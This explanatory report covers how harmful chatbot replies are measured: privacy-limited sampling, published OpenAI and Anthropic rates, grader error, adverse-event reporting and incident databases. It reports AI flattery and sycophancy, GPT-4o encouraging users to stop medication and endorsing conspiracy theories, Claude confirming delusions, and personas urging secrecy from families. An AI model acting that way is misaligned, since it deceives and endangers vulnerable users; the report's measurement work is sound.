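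Project Lily aims to improve ChatGPT's replies, not to estimate how often they are harmful. But a prevalence estimate requires the same kind of reading, so users' objections to the project would probably apply to the estimate too. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox they didn't think users knew about the practice. Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that Europe's top court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting the data has the duty to tell users.

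The most efficient samples intrude most on vulnerable users. In the design that required grading 33,000 flagged and 109,000 unflagged conversations, people would read 47% of the flagged conversations but only 1.6% of the others, so users who had written about suicide would be the most likely to have their conversations read.

The developer can limit the intrusion by doing this reading once for each version of the grader instead of weekly, and by letting only a few trained people do it, using a secure system that records what they open. Redaction also helps, but it can remove information the reader needs. For example, if a program deletes a user's age, the reader may not realise the user is a child.

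### How privacy rules affect the estimate

Researchers can't check a grader against conversations that nobody may read. Anthropic had this problem in its pilot with outside researchers. The results depended on how the researchers worded their questions, and Anthropic says errors were hard to catch because no one could read the underlying text. The researchers had tested their questions on the public WildChat conversations, but some that worked well there gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had produced misleading descriptions. Even Clio's original accuracy figures relied partly on staff reading real conversations.

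Letting users opt out protects them but also changes who is in the sample. In Anthropic's pilot, the conversations from its coding tool, Claude Code, came only from users who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models.

Opt-outs can also create a false trend. Suppose the example service starts with everyone in its sample, and then a news story about contractors reading chats leads some users to opt out. The sample loses half of the 7,000 weekly conversations with people in distress, but only a tenth of the rest. It now contains 490 harmful replies in about 6.3 million conversations, a rate of 0.0078%. The measured rate of harm has fallen by 22%, although the chatbot hasn't changed.

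The developer could correct for this if it still knew how many conversations of each kind took place. It would apply the 5% rate from the remaining distressed conversations to all 7,000, do the same for the other conversations using their own rate, and get back to 700. This requires automatically counting the conversations of people who opted out, and they may not have agreed to that. The correction also assumes that people who opted out get harmful replies as often as similar people who stayed, which the developer can't check without reading the opted-out conversations.

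Deletion causes a similar bias, because people may be especially likely to delete conversations that upset or embarrassed them. Keeping deleted conversations doesn't necessarily make them available for measurement. In 2025, a court order forced OpenAI to keep deleted and temporary ChatGPT conversations, but only a few legal and security staff could see them, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*.

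How long a developer keeps conversations can also depend on the user's choices. Plushcap (2025), a site that summarises company blogs, reports that Anthropic extended storage to five years for users who let it train on their chats. A developer with a rule like this could regrade conversations from several years ago under a new definition only if the users had allowed training.

The developer can have a model grade each conversation as soon as it ends and store only the verdict, so that the count includes conversations users later delete. But once the text is gone, people can't check the verdicts, and the developer can't regrade the conversations when it improves the grader.

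## Read the rates that companies have published

Several companies have published rates from live traffic. The best-known rates measure the state of users, not the quality of the chatbot's replies, and readers often confuse the two.

### OpenAI's figures for users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot:

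| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% comes to about 1.2 million people who wrote something suggesting they might take their own lives. The figure doesn't show how many of them got a harmful reply, or whether ChatGPT had made anyone's distress worse. The rows can't be added together, because one person can show several of these signs.

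The two suicide figures count different things, since only the message figure includes implicit signs. The psychosis figures seem more comparable. The share of messages is a seventh of the share of users, so if the average user sent 70 messages a week, the average affected user sent about 10 that showed signs of psychosis or mania. Because OpenAI rounded its figures, the number could be from about 5 to 16. If the flags are right, most of these users sent more than one such message.

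OpenAI doesn't give the precision of its classifiers, so it is unclear how many of the flags are right. In a footnote, it explains that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, as in testing for a rare disease. It also doesn't give the classifiers' sensitivity or say whether it corrected the rates for classification errors.

False flags could distort the user rates much more than the message rates. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and each user sends 100 messages a week. The mistakes would add 0.001 percentage points to the message rate, a tenth of the 0.01% that OpenAI published for psychosis and mania. But if one flagged message is enough for a user to be counted, the mistakes would add about 0.1 percentage points to the user rate, more than the published figure of 0.07%.

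OpenAI calls the figures its best current estimates and warns that they may change materially. They are still useful for planning because they suggest that very large numbers of people in serious distress write to ChatGPT. Even a small failure rate in those conversations would therefore affect many people.

### What OpenAI published about ChatGPT's replies

OpenAI did measure how often ChatGPT's replies fell short of what it wanted, but it published only the change. After an update to GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT, such replies became 65% to 80% less common in live traffic. OpenAI also reported results from automated tests on difficult conversations and from clinicians who rated replies. The table gives the fall in unsatisfactory replies by each measure, with the middle column calculated from the test scores:

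| Subject | Live traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Automated tests, compared with August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 94% | 42% |

All nine figures point to an improvement, but its size depends on the conversations, the grader and the older model used for comparison. None of them gives the prevalence of harmful replies. For the example service, a 65% fall could mean going from 2,000 harmful replies a week to 700, or from 20,000 to 7,000. OpenAI must have had some estimate of the rate in live traffic before and after the update to calculate the fall, so it could have published both estimates with a margin of error.

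The percentage change may be more reliable than the rates themselves. If a grader misses half of the bad replies both before and after an update, both rates are too low but the percentage fall is correct. False flags can still distort the percentage, though. If bad replies fall from 100 to 10 while the grader wrongly flags 50 good replies each time, the measured total falls from 150 to 60, a drop of 60% instead of 90%. OpenAI's figures might therefore understate the improvement.

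The missing rate can't be reliably calculated from the other numbers. In the automated tests, 9% of the updated model's replies about suicide and self-harm fell short, and 0.05% of live messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts. Multiplying the two gives 4.5 bad replies per 100,000 messages, but OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to draw bad replies, and it cautions that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The calculation also leaves out distressed users whom the classifier missed.

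OpenAI counted replies that did "not fully comply" with its guidelines, but such replies are not necessarily harmful. They could include omissions as well as encouragement to self-harm. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Some of that agreement is due to chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, would be 0.42 to 0.54 if the clinicians judged half of the replies undesirable, and 0.09 to 0.28 if they judged only a fifth undesirable.

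### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

The study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues is more informative because it gives absolute rates for a random sample of conversations and describes how the researchers produced them. They looked for three ways a conversation could undermine a user's judgement. In *reality distortion*, the chatbot leads the user towards false beliefs. In *value-judgement distortion*, the user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot. In *action distortion*, the user lets it make personal decisions or write personal messages, such as a break-up text.

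The researchers drew 1,499,397 conversations at random from a week of consumer traffic in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each of these from "none" to "severe" for the three kinds of distortion. It also graded four conditions that might make them more likely, including the user's vulnerability. Anthropic published these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

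| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value-judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

The rate for severe reality distortion, 0.076%, is the closest to a rate of harmful outputs, because the severe level for the other two kinds of distortion depends mainly on what the user does, for example whether they hand over decisions in many areas of their life. But it doesn't show how often Claude confirmed a delusion, because it also includes replies that gave the user fabricated information.

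The ranking of the three kinds depends on the severity threshold. Among severe cases, reality distortion is the most common and action distortion the least common. The order reverses when moderate cases are included, with about 13,200 conversations showing action distortion and 7,200 showing reality distortion.

Rates also varied widely by topic. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe distortion of some kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. (The chart in Anthropic's summary puts relationships nearer 9.5%.) The rate was close to zero for software development, which made up about 40% of conversations. If all of those moved to a separate coding app, the overall rate would rise by about two-thirds without any change in Claude's behavior.

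To convey the scale, the researchers applied their rates to an imaginary chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. About 76,000 of those conversations would involve severe reality distortion, and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. This is a fair illustration, but it assumes that the imaginary chatbot behaves like Claude and has similar users.

### How far to trust the grading

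The sample contained about 1,140 conversations graded as severe reality distortion, so the margin from sampling chance is only ±6%. Mistakes by the two models could affect the estimate far more.

The researchers tested the screening model on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. It discarded 78% of them, including 12% of the conversations that the larger model graded moderate or severe on any scale. If it missed the same share in live traffic, the true number of such conversations would be about 14% higher than the study found. But the researchers compared the screening model with the larger model, not with people's judgments, so the test couldn't reveal distortion that both models missed.

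The test was also small compared with the amount of traffic discarded. Even if none of the 3,920 or so discarded test conversations had contained severe reality distortion, the rate among discarded conversations could still have been as high as 0.077%, by the rule of three. The screen discarded 1.39 million live conversations, so that rate would mean about 1,060 missed cases, nearly as many as the study found.

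To check the larger model's grades, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. The model gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The second figure doesn't show whether the model can distinguish moderate cases from severe ones, because a model that graded every moderate conversation as severe would still be within one level every time.

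The boundary between moderate and severe matters because moderate cases greatly outnumber severe ones. If the published rates were true and the model wrongly graded one in ten moderate conversations as severe, the measured rate of severe reality distortion would be about 50% too high, and the rate of severe action distortion would be more than six times too high.

The 50 conversations were all in English and came from users who had given feedback, and the researchers deliberately included extra severe cases, so the 74% doesn't carry over directly to live traffic. Only one person rated the conversations, so it is also unknown how often two people would have agreed. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the study offers a broad picture and not "high-precision estimates". It is good evidence that severe cases are a small share of conversations but numerous in absolute terms, and much weaker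 evidence that the rate of severe reality distortion is 0.076% rather than, say, half or twice that.

### Signs that users were affected

The larger model also checked conversations with moderate or severe distortion for signs that the distortion had taken effect, which the researchers call *actualised* distortion. It found actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations and actualised action distortion in 0.018%, but no actualised value-judgement distortion. Some users had adopted conspiracy theories and ended relationships or confronted people as a result. Others had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it.

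This evidence comes closer to showing actual harm than most chat logs do, although adopting a false belief doesn't always cause injury or loss. The researchers think the figures are probably too low, because people who regret following the chatbot's advice may never return to say so, and people who believe something false may not know it's false.

False positives could make these rates too high. The 0.018% represents about 270 conversations, flagged among the 13,200 with moderate or severe action distortion. If the classifier wrongly flagged regret or inauthentic action in 2% of those 13,200, the errors alone would account for the whole figure. For reality distortion, the error rate would have to be about 10%. The researchers had only a handful of positive examples for refining these two classifiers. They argue that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many obvious mistakes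 when they searched a larger set of conversations. That is plausible, but they don't report an error rate, so it isn't safe to treat the figures as lower bounds.

### User ratings and the apparent rise over time

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those the model flagged for moderate or severe distortion of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or judgement, but it stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A developer that looked for harm only in conversations rated thumbs-down would miss many of these cases.

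The researchers used the same rated conversations to study change over time, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period. The share with moderate or severe distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic writes near the top of its summary that the rate of potentially disempowering conversations "is increasing over time", but explains only later that the trend comes from rated conversations.

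Feedback can produce such a trend even if the rest of the traffic doesn't change. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 50 (5%) are distorting and 500 are complaints about basic errors. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100 and all the other ratings stay the same, the distorting share rises to 8.3%. Sharma and colleagues suggest this explanation, along with changes in who gives feedback and in how willing people are to discuss personal problems.

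Conversations about high-risk topics became more common, but that can't account for the whole trend, because the rate also rose within those topics. The rise began around the time that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and a new model would probably cause a more sudden jump. The trend is a reason to draw comparable random samples every few months, to see whether the rate in ordinary traffic is rising too.

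### Rates for the replies themselves

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports how often Claude showed *sycophancy*, meaning excessive agreement or praise, when people asked for personal advice. From a random sample of 1 million conversations in March and April 2026, Anthropic kept one per user, or about 639,000. In about 38,000 of these, the user asked for advice about their own life. A model grader found sycophancy in 9% of those 38,000 conversations. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Relationships accounted for 12% of the requests for advice but about a third of the sycophantic conversations.

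Sycophancy is a risky feature, not a harmful output in itself, and the 9% applies only to conversations in which people asked for advice. Because the sample kept one conversation per user, somebody with 50 conversations counts as much as somebody with one, so the 9% isn't a rate per conversation. It also isn't the share of users who received a sycophantic reply, since their other conversations weren't graded.

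Anthropic checked a small number of the grades by hand, using conversations that users had shared as feedback. Some of the figures are slightly inconsistent. Anthropic reports sycophancy in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of the others. Since users pushed back in roughly 16% of conversations, the overall rate should be a little over 10%, but Anthropic reports 9%.

OpenAI now publishes rates for harmful replies too. These are forecasts, which it makes before a release by having the new model continue real conversations. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that 0.056% of the model's turns would potentially break OpenAI's harassment policy. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) put the figure for the next model at 0.0086%.

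The apparent 85% improvement on harassment in under three months probably came largely from a change in OpenAI's method between the two estimates. OpenAI warns that the old estimates can't be compared with the new ones. When it ran both models through the new method, the harassment rate didn't change significantly. The only significant changes were a rise in sexual content that broke the rules, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and a fall in disallowed replies about mental health, from 0.03% to 0.02%.

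These forecasts cover what the model writes before OpenAI's other safeguards act on it, so users should see harmful replies less often than forecast. The cards also contain scores from deliberately difficult tests, which are easy to mistake for live rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its results for users under 18 are not estimates of how often the behaviours occur in typical use.

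OpenAI reported no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance during online experiments with GPT-5.5 Instant. The strength of this evidence depends on how many conversations the experiments included. If each version of a chatbot handles 100,000 conversations, and the new version doubles the rate of a harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the developer would expect about 10 cases from the old version and 20 from the new. A standard significance test would miss that doubling more than half the time.

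One of the earliest company rates came from Snap, which owns Snapchat. According to Business2Community, Snap reviewed the replies of its chatbot My AI in 2023 and classified 0.01% as "non-conforming", meaning that they broke its rules on matters such as hate speech, violence and sexually explicit language. Many of these replies repeated inappropriate words that the user had typed first. Snap had released the chatbot six weeks earlier, starting with paying subscribers, so the rate described an unusual group of users. Snap's rate equals the example service's true rate, but it is a share of replies rather than conversations.

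### Why the figures can't rank companies

| Source | Rate | What it counts | Share of what | Which traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | 0.07%; 0.01% | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | Weekly users; messages | ChatGPT |
| Sharma and colleagues | 0.076% | Conversations in which the chatbot confirms delusions or fabricates information | Conversations | Consumer version of Claude, without users who showed malicious intent |
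| Anthropic, April 2026 | 9% | Excessive agreement or praise | Requests for personal advice, one conversation per user | Claude.ai |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 0.02% | Disallowed replies about mental health | Turns | Forecast for text-only ChatGPT conversations, before other safeguards, from users who allow use of their data |
| Snap, 2023 | 0.01% | Replies that break content rules | Replies | My AI, early in its release |

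The 0.076% of Claude conversations in the second row is almost eight times the 0.01% of ChatGPT messages in the first, but this doesn't show that Claude is worse, because the two rates use different units and measure different things. The difference in units alone could reverse the ranking. If ChatGPT conversations contained 10 messages each, 0.01% of messages could come from as few as 0.01% of conversations, if every message in those conversations was flagged, or as many as 0.1%, if only one message in each was. The ChatGPT rate also describes users, while the Claude rate describes the chatbot's replies. A chatbot that attracted many people with psychosis and answered them all well would have a high rate on the first measure and a rate of zero on the second.

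The most comparable rates are OpenAI's 0.15% of users with signs of suicidal planning or intent and the roughly 0.3% of Claude conversations with a severely vulnerable user. Both describe the user. But severe vulnerability also includes people facing domestic violence, financial collapse or several other crises at once, and OpenAI's rate is a share of users rather than conversations.

Shared definitions would remove some of these problems. Sharma and colleagues published their grading instructions so that other companies could use them. A company that used them would still need to check the resulting grades against human grades on its own chatbot's conversations.

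Overall rates can also differ because chatbots have different mixes of users. Suppose two chatbots both give harmful responses in 8% of conversations about relationships and 0.5% of all others. If relationships make up 5% of conversations on the first and 15% on the second, their overall rates are 0.9% and 1.6%. The second looks nearly twice as bad, although the two respond equally well to the same kinds of request. A fair comparison of the chatbots therefore requires separate rates for each topic. A regulator who wants to know how many harmful conversations each company is responsible for also needs the overall rates and the number of conversations.

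## Collect reports of harm from users and professionals

Chat logs seldom record actual harm, so a developer usually learns of an injury only if someone reports it. *Spontaneous reporting* means collecting accounts of suspected harm that people choose to send in. Drug regulators have done this for decades, and the reports have uncovered dangers that trials missed. But such reports can't show how often a harm occurs, whether they concern drugs or chatbots.

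### How drug regulators collect reports

In March 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), which had collected American reports of side effects for years, with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). AEMS also displays reports from VAERS, the equivalent system for vaccines. The FDA had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven separate databases, for products ranging from medicines to animal food.

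Patients and doctors can report a drug's side effects voluntarily, but manufacturers have legal duties to report. Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard* describes the most urgent kind of report, which a manufacturer files when a patient has a serious outcome that the drug's label doesn't warn about. Anyone can report to VAERS, and healthcare providers and vaccine makers must report certain events, according to CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs a similar system called the Yellow Card scheme.

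A Yellow Card must name the suspected drug, the suspected reaction and the person reporting it, and give at least one detail about the patient, such as their age or sex. In *What to include in your Yellow Card of an adverse drug reaction*, MHRA also asks for the dose, the dates, the outcome and any other drugs the patient took in the previous three months. Reporters need only suspect that the drug caused the reaction, according to MHRA's *The Yellow Card scheme*.

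A report about a chatbot could follow the same pattern, naming the app and model version instead of the drug. It could also include the conversation, so an assessor could read exactly what the chatbot wrote and when. That would make it better evidence than most drug reports, since patients may not remember which tablets they took.

Reviewers later assess whether the product caused the harm. For drugs, one common method is the Naranjo scale, in which they add up points for the answers to ten questions. A case gains two points if the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again, and loses one if something else could have caused the reaction. The drug is rated a definite cause if the total is nine or more, probable if it is five to eight, possible if it is one to four, and doubtful if it is zero or less.

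Some of these questions would work for chatbots. An assessor could ask whether a user's delusions faded when they stopped using the chatbot and returned when they started again. Others, such as whether a blood test found the drug, have no equivalent for chatbots. Timing is also weaker evidence than it is for a drug, because becoming unwell may lead someone to use a chatbot more.

### Why the number of reports gives no rate

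The FDA warns that nobody can use its reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs. One reason is that regulators usually don't know how many people took the product. CDC notes an exception for COVID-19 vaccines during the public health emergency, when it received reliable counts of doses. A chatbot developer always knows how much its chatbot is used, but that doesn't help much if most harm goes unreported.

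According to VAERS's guide to its data, the system receives reports of only a small fraction of adverse events. The fraction varies widely, because people are much more likely to report a seizure than a sore arm. In a 2006 review of 37 studies of drug side effects, Hazell and Shakir found that a median of 94% went unreported. Reporting can be much more complete for a dramatic event soon after an injection. Miller and colleagues estimated in 2020 that VAERS had received reports of between 13% and 76% of cases of anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), depending on the vaccine.

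Suppose people report one in 200 of the example service's harmful replies. The 700 harmful replies a week then produce an average of 3.5 reports. Dividing 3.5 by the week's 7 million conversations gives a rate of one in 2 million, which is 200 times too low. The developer can't correct for this because it doesn't know the reporting rate. If it guessed that people report one in 20, it would estimate 70 harmful replies a week, and if it guessed one in 1,000, it would estimate 3,500.

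The reporting rate also changes over time. CDC warns that media attention can increase the number of reports, because people who hear about a side effect may report any health problem they have after a vaccination. Here is what might happen at the example service if a news story tripled the share of harmful replies that people report:

| | Harmful replies a week | Share reported | Reports a week |
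|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 700 | 0.5% | 3.5 |
| After the news story | 700 | 1.5% | 10.5 |
| After the news story and a fix that halves the harm | 350 | 1.5% | 5.25 |

In the last row, the developer has halved the harm, but reports are 50% higher than in an ordinary week. Counts this small also vary a lot by chance. With an average of 3.5 reports a week, about one week in 15 would have seven or more even if nothing had changed.

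Some reports describe harm that the product didn't cause. VAERS's guide gives the example of sudden infant death syndrome, which is most common at the age when babies get most of their vaccines, so some babies die shortly after a vaccination by coincidence. Chatbot users also die by coincidence. At roughly the US suicide rate of 14 per 100,000 people a year, about 140 of the example service's million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Many of them might have used it in their last week. A relative who found the conversations could reasonably report the death, and only a careful reading of each case could show whether the chatbot had contributed.

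Several people may also report the same event. Until May 2025, the public VAERS data included only the first report for each patient, vaccine and dose. They now include later reports too, so counting rows gives a higher total without any additional events. The MHRA tries to detect duplicates and link them. A chatbot user, their mother and their therapist might all report the same conversation. A developer could match the reports using the conversation's ID, but an outside organisation that received them without names or transcripts probably couldn't.

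### What reports can reveal

Reports are most useful for finding harms that nobody was looking for. According to the MHRA, doctors had prescribed aspirin for about eight decades before anyone linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness in children. Reports can also help identify who is at risk. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) describe how doctors noticed heart inflammation in individual patients after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analysis of VAERS reports indicated that the extra risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that officials could have confirmed this sooner if they had broken the reports down by age and sex from the start.

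If several users report that a chatbot persona asks them to keep secrets from their families, the developer can define that behaviour, add the definition to the grader's instructions and measure how often it occurs in a random sample of conversations.

### Compare the mix of reports

Regulators with millions of reports can't read them all, so they look for products with an unusually large share of one kind of report. Suppose a database contains 14,000 reports about a chatbot, of which 2,000 concern one version of the model:

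| | Self-harm reports | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The version in question | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |
| All other versions | 60 | 11,940 | 12,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* compares the two shares. Self-harm makes up 40 of 2,000 reports for this version, or 2%, and 60 of 12,000 for the others, or 0.5%, so the ratio is 4.0. The *reporting odds ratio* divides self-harm reports by other reports, instead of by all reports:

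reporting odds ratio = (40 / 1,960) / (60 / 11,940) = 4.1

The two ratios are always similar when the harm makes up a small share of reports. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio comes from the four counts:

4.1 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/40 + 1/1,960 + 1/60 + 1/11,940))

This runs from 2.7 to 6.1, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A common rule of thumb for drugs is to investigate when the proportional reporting ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the difference is statistically significant. This version would easily meet those criteria.

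The version may be no more dangerous than the others, despite its ratio of 4. Suppose it handled half of all conversations and the other versions handled the other half. It received 40 self-harm reports and they received 60, so it received a third fewer per conversation. Its ratio is high only because it received few reports about anything else, perhaps because it makes fewer factual errors. If it had received 8,000 reports in total instead of 2,000, with the same 40 about self-harm, its ratio would be 1.0.

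A news story about this version and suicide could also raise the ratio, as could a group of users who are more vulnerable than average. A developer that checks 50 kinds of harm across 20 versions makes 1,000 comparisons, and about 25 of them would have a confidence interval entirely above 1 by chance alone. *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, from the Association of Immunization Managers, reports that users must acknowledge before opening the AEMS dashboard that its data alone can't establish event rates or compare them between products.

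These ratios make up for not knowing the total number of conversations. A chatbot developer knows that number, so it can directly compare self-harm reports per conversation between two versions of its chatbot. The comparison is fair if users of both versions are equally likely to report harm. The developer can make this more likely by running both versions at the same time with the same reporting button. The ratios are more useful to outsiders who have only the reports.

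### Estimate how many cases nobody reported

*Capture-recapture* uses the overlap between two sources to estimate how many cases both missed. Ecologists developed it to count animals. For example, they catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch another batch and count how many are marked.

Suppose 60 people harmed by a chatbot report it to the developer, doctors report 50 cases to a regulator, and 10 people appear on both lists. The developer's list contains 10 of the doctors' 50 cases, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all cases, there must be 300 in total:

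estimated total = (60 × 50) / 10 = 300

The two lists name only 100 different people, so the other 200 are on neither.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more or less likely to be on the other. This assumption often fails. If doctors urge their patients to tell the developer, the overlap might rise from 10 to 25, and the estimate would fall to 120. If people who talk to a doctor feel no need to contact the developer, the overlap might be only five, and the estimate would be 600. The estimate would also double if five of the 10 people couldn't be matched because their reports were anonymous.

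A bigger problem is that people who don't realise a chatbot has harmed them won't appear on either list. Users sometimes even approve of replies that mislead them. If 300 people recognised the harm and another 400 didn't, the estimate would still be about 300. A third list can reveal some kinds of dependence between the other two, but it won't include those 400 people either.

The method is also useless when reporting rates are low. If two independent sources each received reports of one in 200 of the example service's 36,400 harmful replies a year, each would have about 182 reports, and on average 0.9 replies would appear in both. One match would give an estimate of about 33,000, close to the true total, but two matches would halve that estimate, and with no matches there would be no estimate.

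The developer's own logs are a better second source. If staff read all of the grader's flags, they confirm about 630 harmful replies a week, or 32,760 a year. Users report about 182 a year, and the grader should have flagged about 164 of those. Dividing 32,760 by that share (164/182) gives an estimate of about 36,400 harmful replies a year. But blatant replies are probably both easier to flag and more likely to be reported, so the estimate is probably too low. For example, if the true number were 36,400 and the grader caught only half of all harmful replies but 90% of the reported ones, the estimate would be about 20,200. The comparison is therefore more useful for finding a bad grader, such as one that missed half of the replies users reported, than for confirming that a grader is good.

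### The GPT-4o episode

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained online that it had become too flattering. Some shared replies in which it encouraged people to stop taking their medication or endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later.

Dai and colleagues use this episode to argue that users can find problems that a developer's tests miss, but that social media is an unreliable way to report them. Flattery affected nearly everyone and was easy to demonstrate in a funny screenshot. OpenAI could then see from likes and reposts how many people shared the complaint. A fault that affected only a few people, or developed over months of private conversation, might never have attracted this attention.

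Dai and colleagues contrast OpenAI's reversal of its April update with its response to Reddit posts from about the same time, which described people developing spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT. Some of these cases had been going on for weeks, so the April update couldn't fully explain them. OpenAI made no comparably decisive change in response to these posts. Dai and colleagues suggest that this was partly because Reddit threads and magazine features emphasise individual stories, which are easier to dismiss as isolated cases. They acknowledge a more obvious reason, that OpenAI could undo an update but had no such simple remedy for delusions.

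Even when posts go viral, their number is a poor measure of how common the problem is. Some users had deliberately provoked GPT-4o into outrageous replies, and people repost shocking examples more than ordinary ones. OpenAI could instead have compared random samples of conversations from before and after the update. For a fault as common as flattery, a few hundred conversations from each period would probably have been enough.

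### Turn individual reports into an evaluation

Dai and colleagues propose a more systematic approach called *aggregated individual reporting*. An organisation invites people affected by a particular AI system to report bad experiences with it, combines the reports over time to look for patterns, and acts when the patterns meet certain conditions. VAERS works this way for vaccines. The researchers know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for an AI system.

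Most existing schemes lack the last step. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to answer the customer. But the process isn't designed to find out whether thousands of customers have the same problem. Outside researchers have found such patterns in the bureau's data.

The example service could decide in advance to investigate whenever it receives 10 or more reports of self-harm encouragement in a week. With the usual average of 3.5, chance alone would trigger an investigation about once in six years. If harm tripled, reports would reach the threshold in about 60% of weeks. A news story that tripled the reporting rate would trigger investigations just as often, so each investigation should begin with a random sample of conversations to check whether harm has increased.

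Who runs the scheme also matters. A developer can look up the conversation behind a report and change the model, but it may define the problem narrowly or ignore the results. A government agency or charity is more independent and can put pressure on the developer, but it knows only what the reports contain. A hospital that uses an AI product falls between the two. Dai and colleagues cite a hospital system that collected doctors' feedback on an AI tool for writing medical notes. It couldn't change the tool, but it could tell doctors how to use it and pass their complaints to its developer.

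Getting people to report harm at all may be the hardest part. Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad (2025), in *Digital Mental Health Technology*, interviewed 200 people in the UK for the MHRA, including adults with mental health conditions, teenagers and professionals. Most users said they wouldn't report harm from a mental health app even if they recognised it. They didn't know how, thought it would make no difference, or expected it to be too difficult while they were unwell. Few had heard of the Yellow Card scheme. We can't estimate a percentage for the whole population from these interviews, but they suggest that the people most at risk may be among the least likely to report.

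Users were more willing to tell a professional who had recommended the app, which is a good reason to give therapists and doctors their own reporting route. The participants also suggested that apps could periodically ask users how things were going and direct anyone with a bad experience to the Yellow Card scheme. The scheme covers medical devices, including software and AI, according to MHRA's *About the Yellow Card scheme*. But most general-purpose chatbots aren't sold as medical devices, so a user harmed by ChatGPT would probably need to report the harm elsewhere.

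### Incident databases

Several organisations collect accounts of harm from AI in general. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and an OECD monitor automatically searches the news. The Human Line Project, a nonprofit, supports people who have suffered emotional harm from chatbots and gathers their accounts. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, considers such reports valuable for showing what can go wrong, but warns that their coverage is very uneven. Governments don't require anyone to report to these databases, and most people have never heard of them.

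*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well one of these databases, the AI Incident Database, reflects what actually happens. In October 2025 the database contained about 1,200 incidents, mostly from news coverage. The researchers compared its self-driving car incidents with official records from California, where companies testing such cars must report every collision within ten days.

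From January 2019 to February 2025, the database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the official count reached 22. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12), and allowing for delays in news coverage raised the correlation to only 0.20. A regulator relying on the database would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether collisions were becoming more or less common.

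California also requires companies to report how many miles the cars drive. The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly level while mileage grew, so incidents per mile appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the number of incidents is explained by the growth in driving, not worsening safety. That is plausible, but the fall in incidents per mile was not statistically significant. A rise in news stories about harm from chatbots could likewise come from a more harmful model, more users or greater interest among journalists.

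Abraham and colleagues propose that experts stop trying to get a rate from these data and instead judge which of six phases a harm is in, as health officials do in an epidemic:

1. No evidence that it has occurred
2. Rare
3. Growing faster than use of the technology, without effective safeguards
4. Persistently common, without effective safeguards
5. Still common, but less frequent and less severe because of safeguards
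6. Rare because of safeguards

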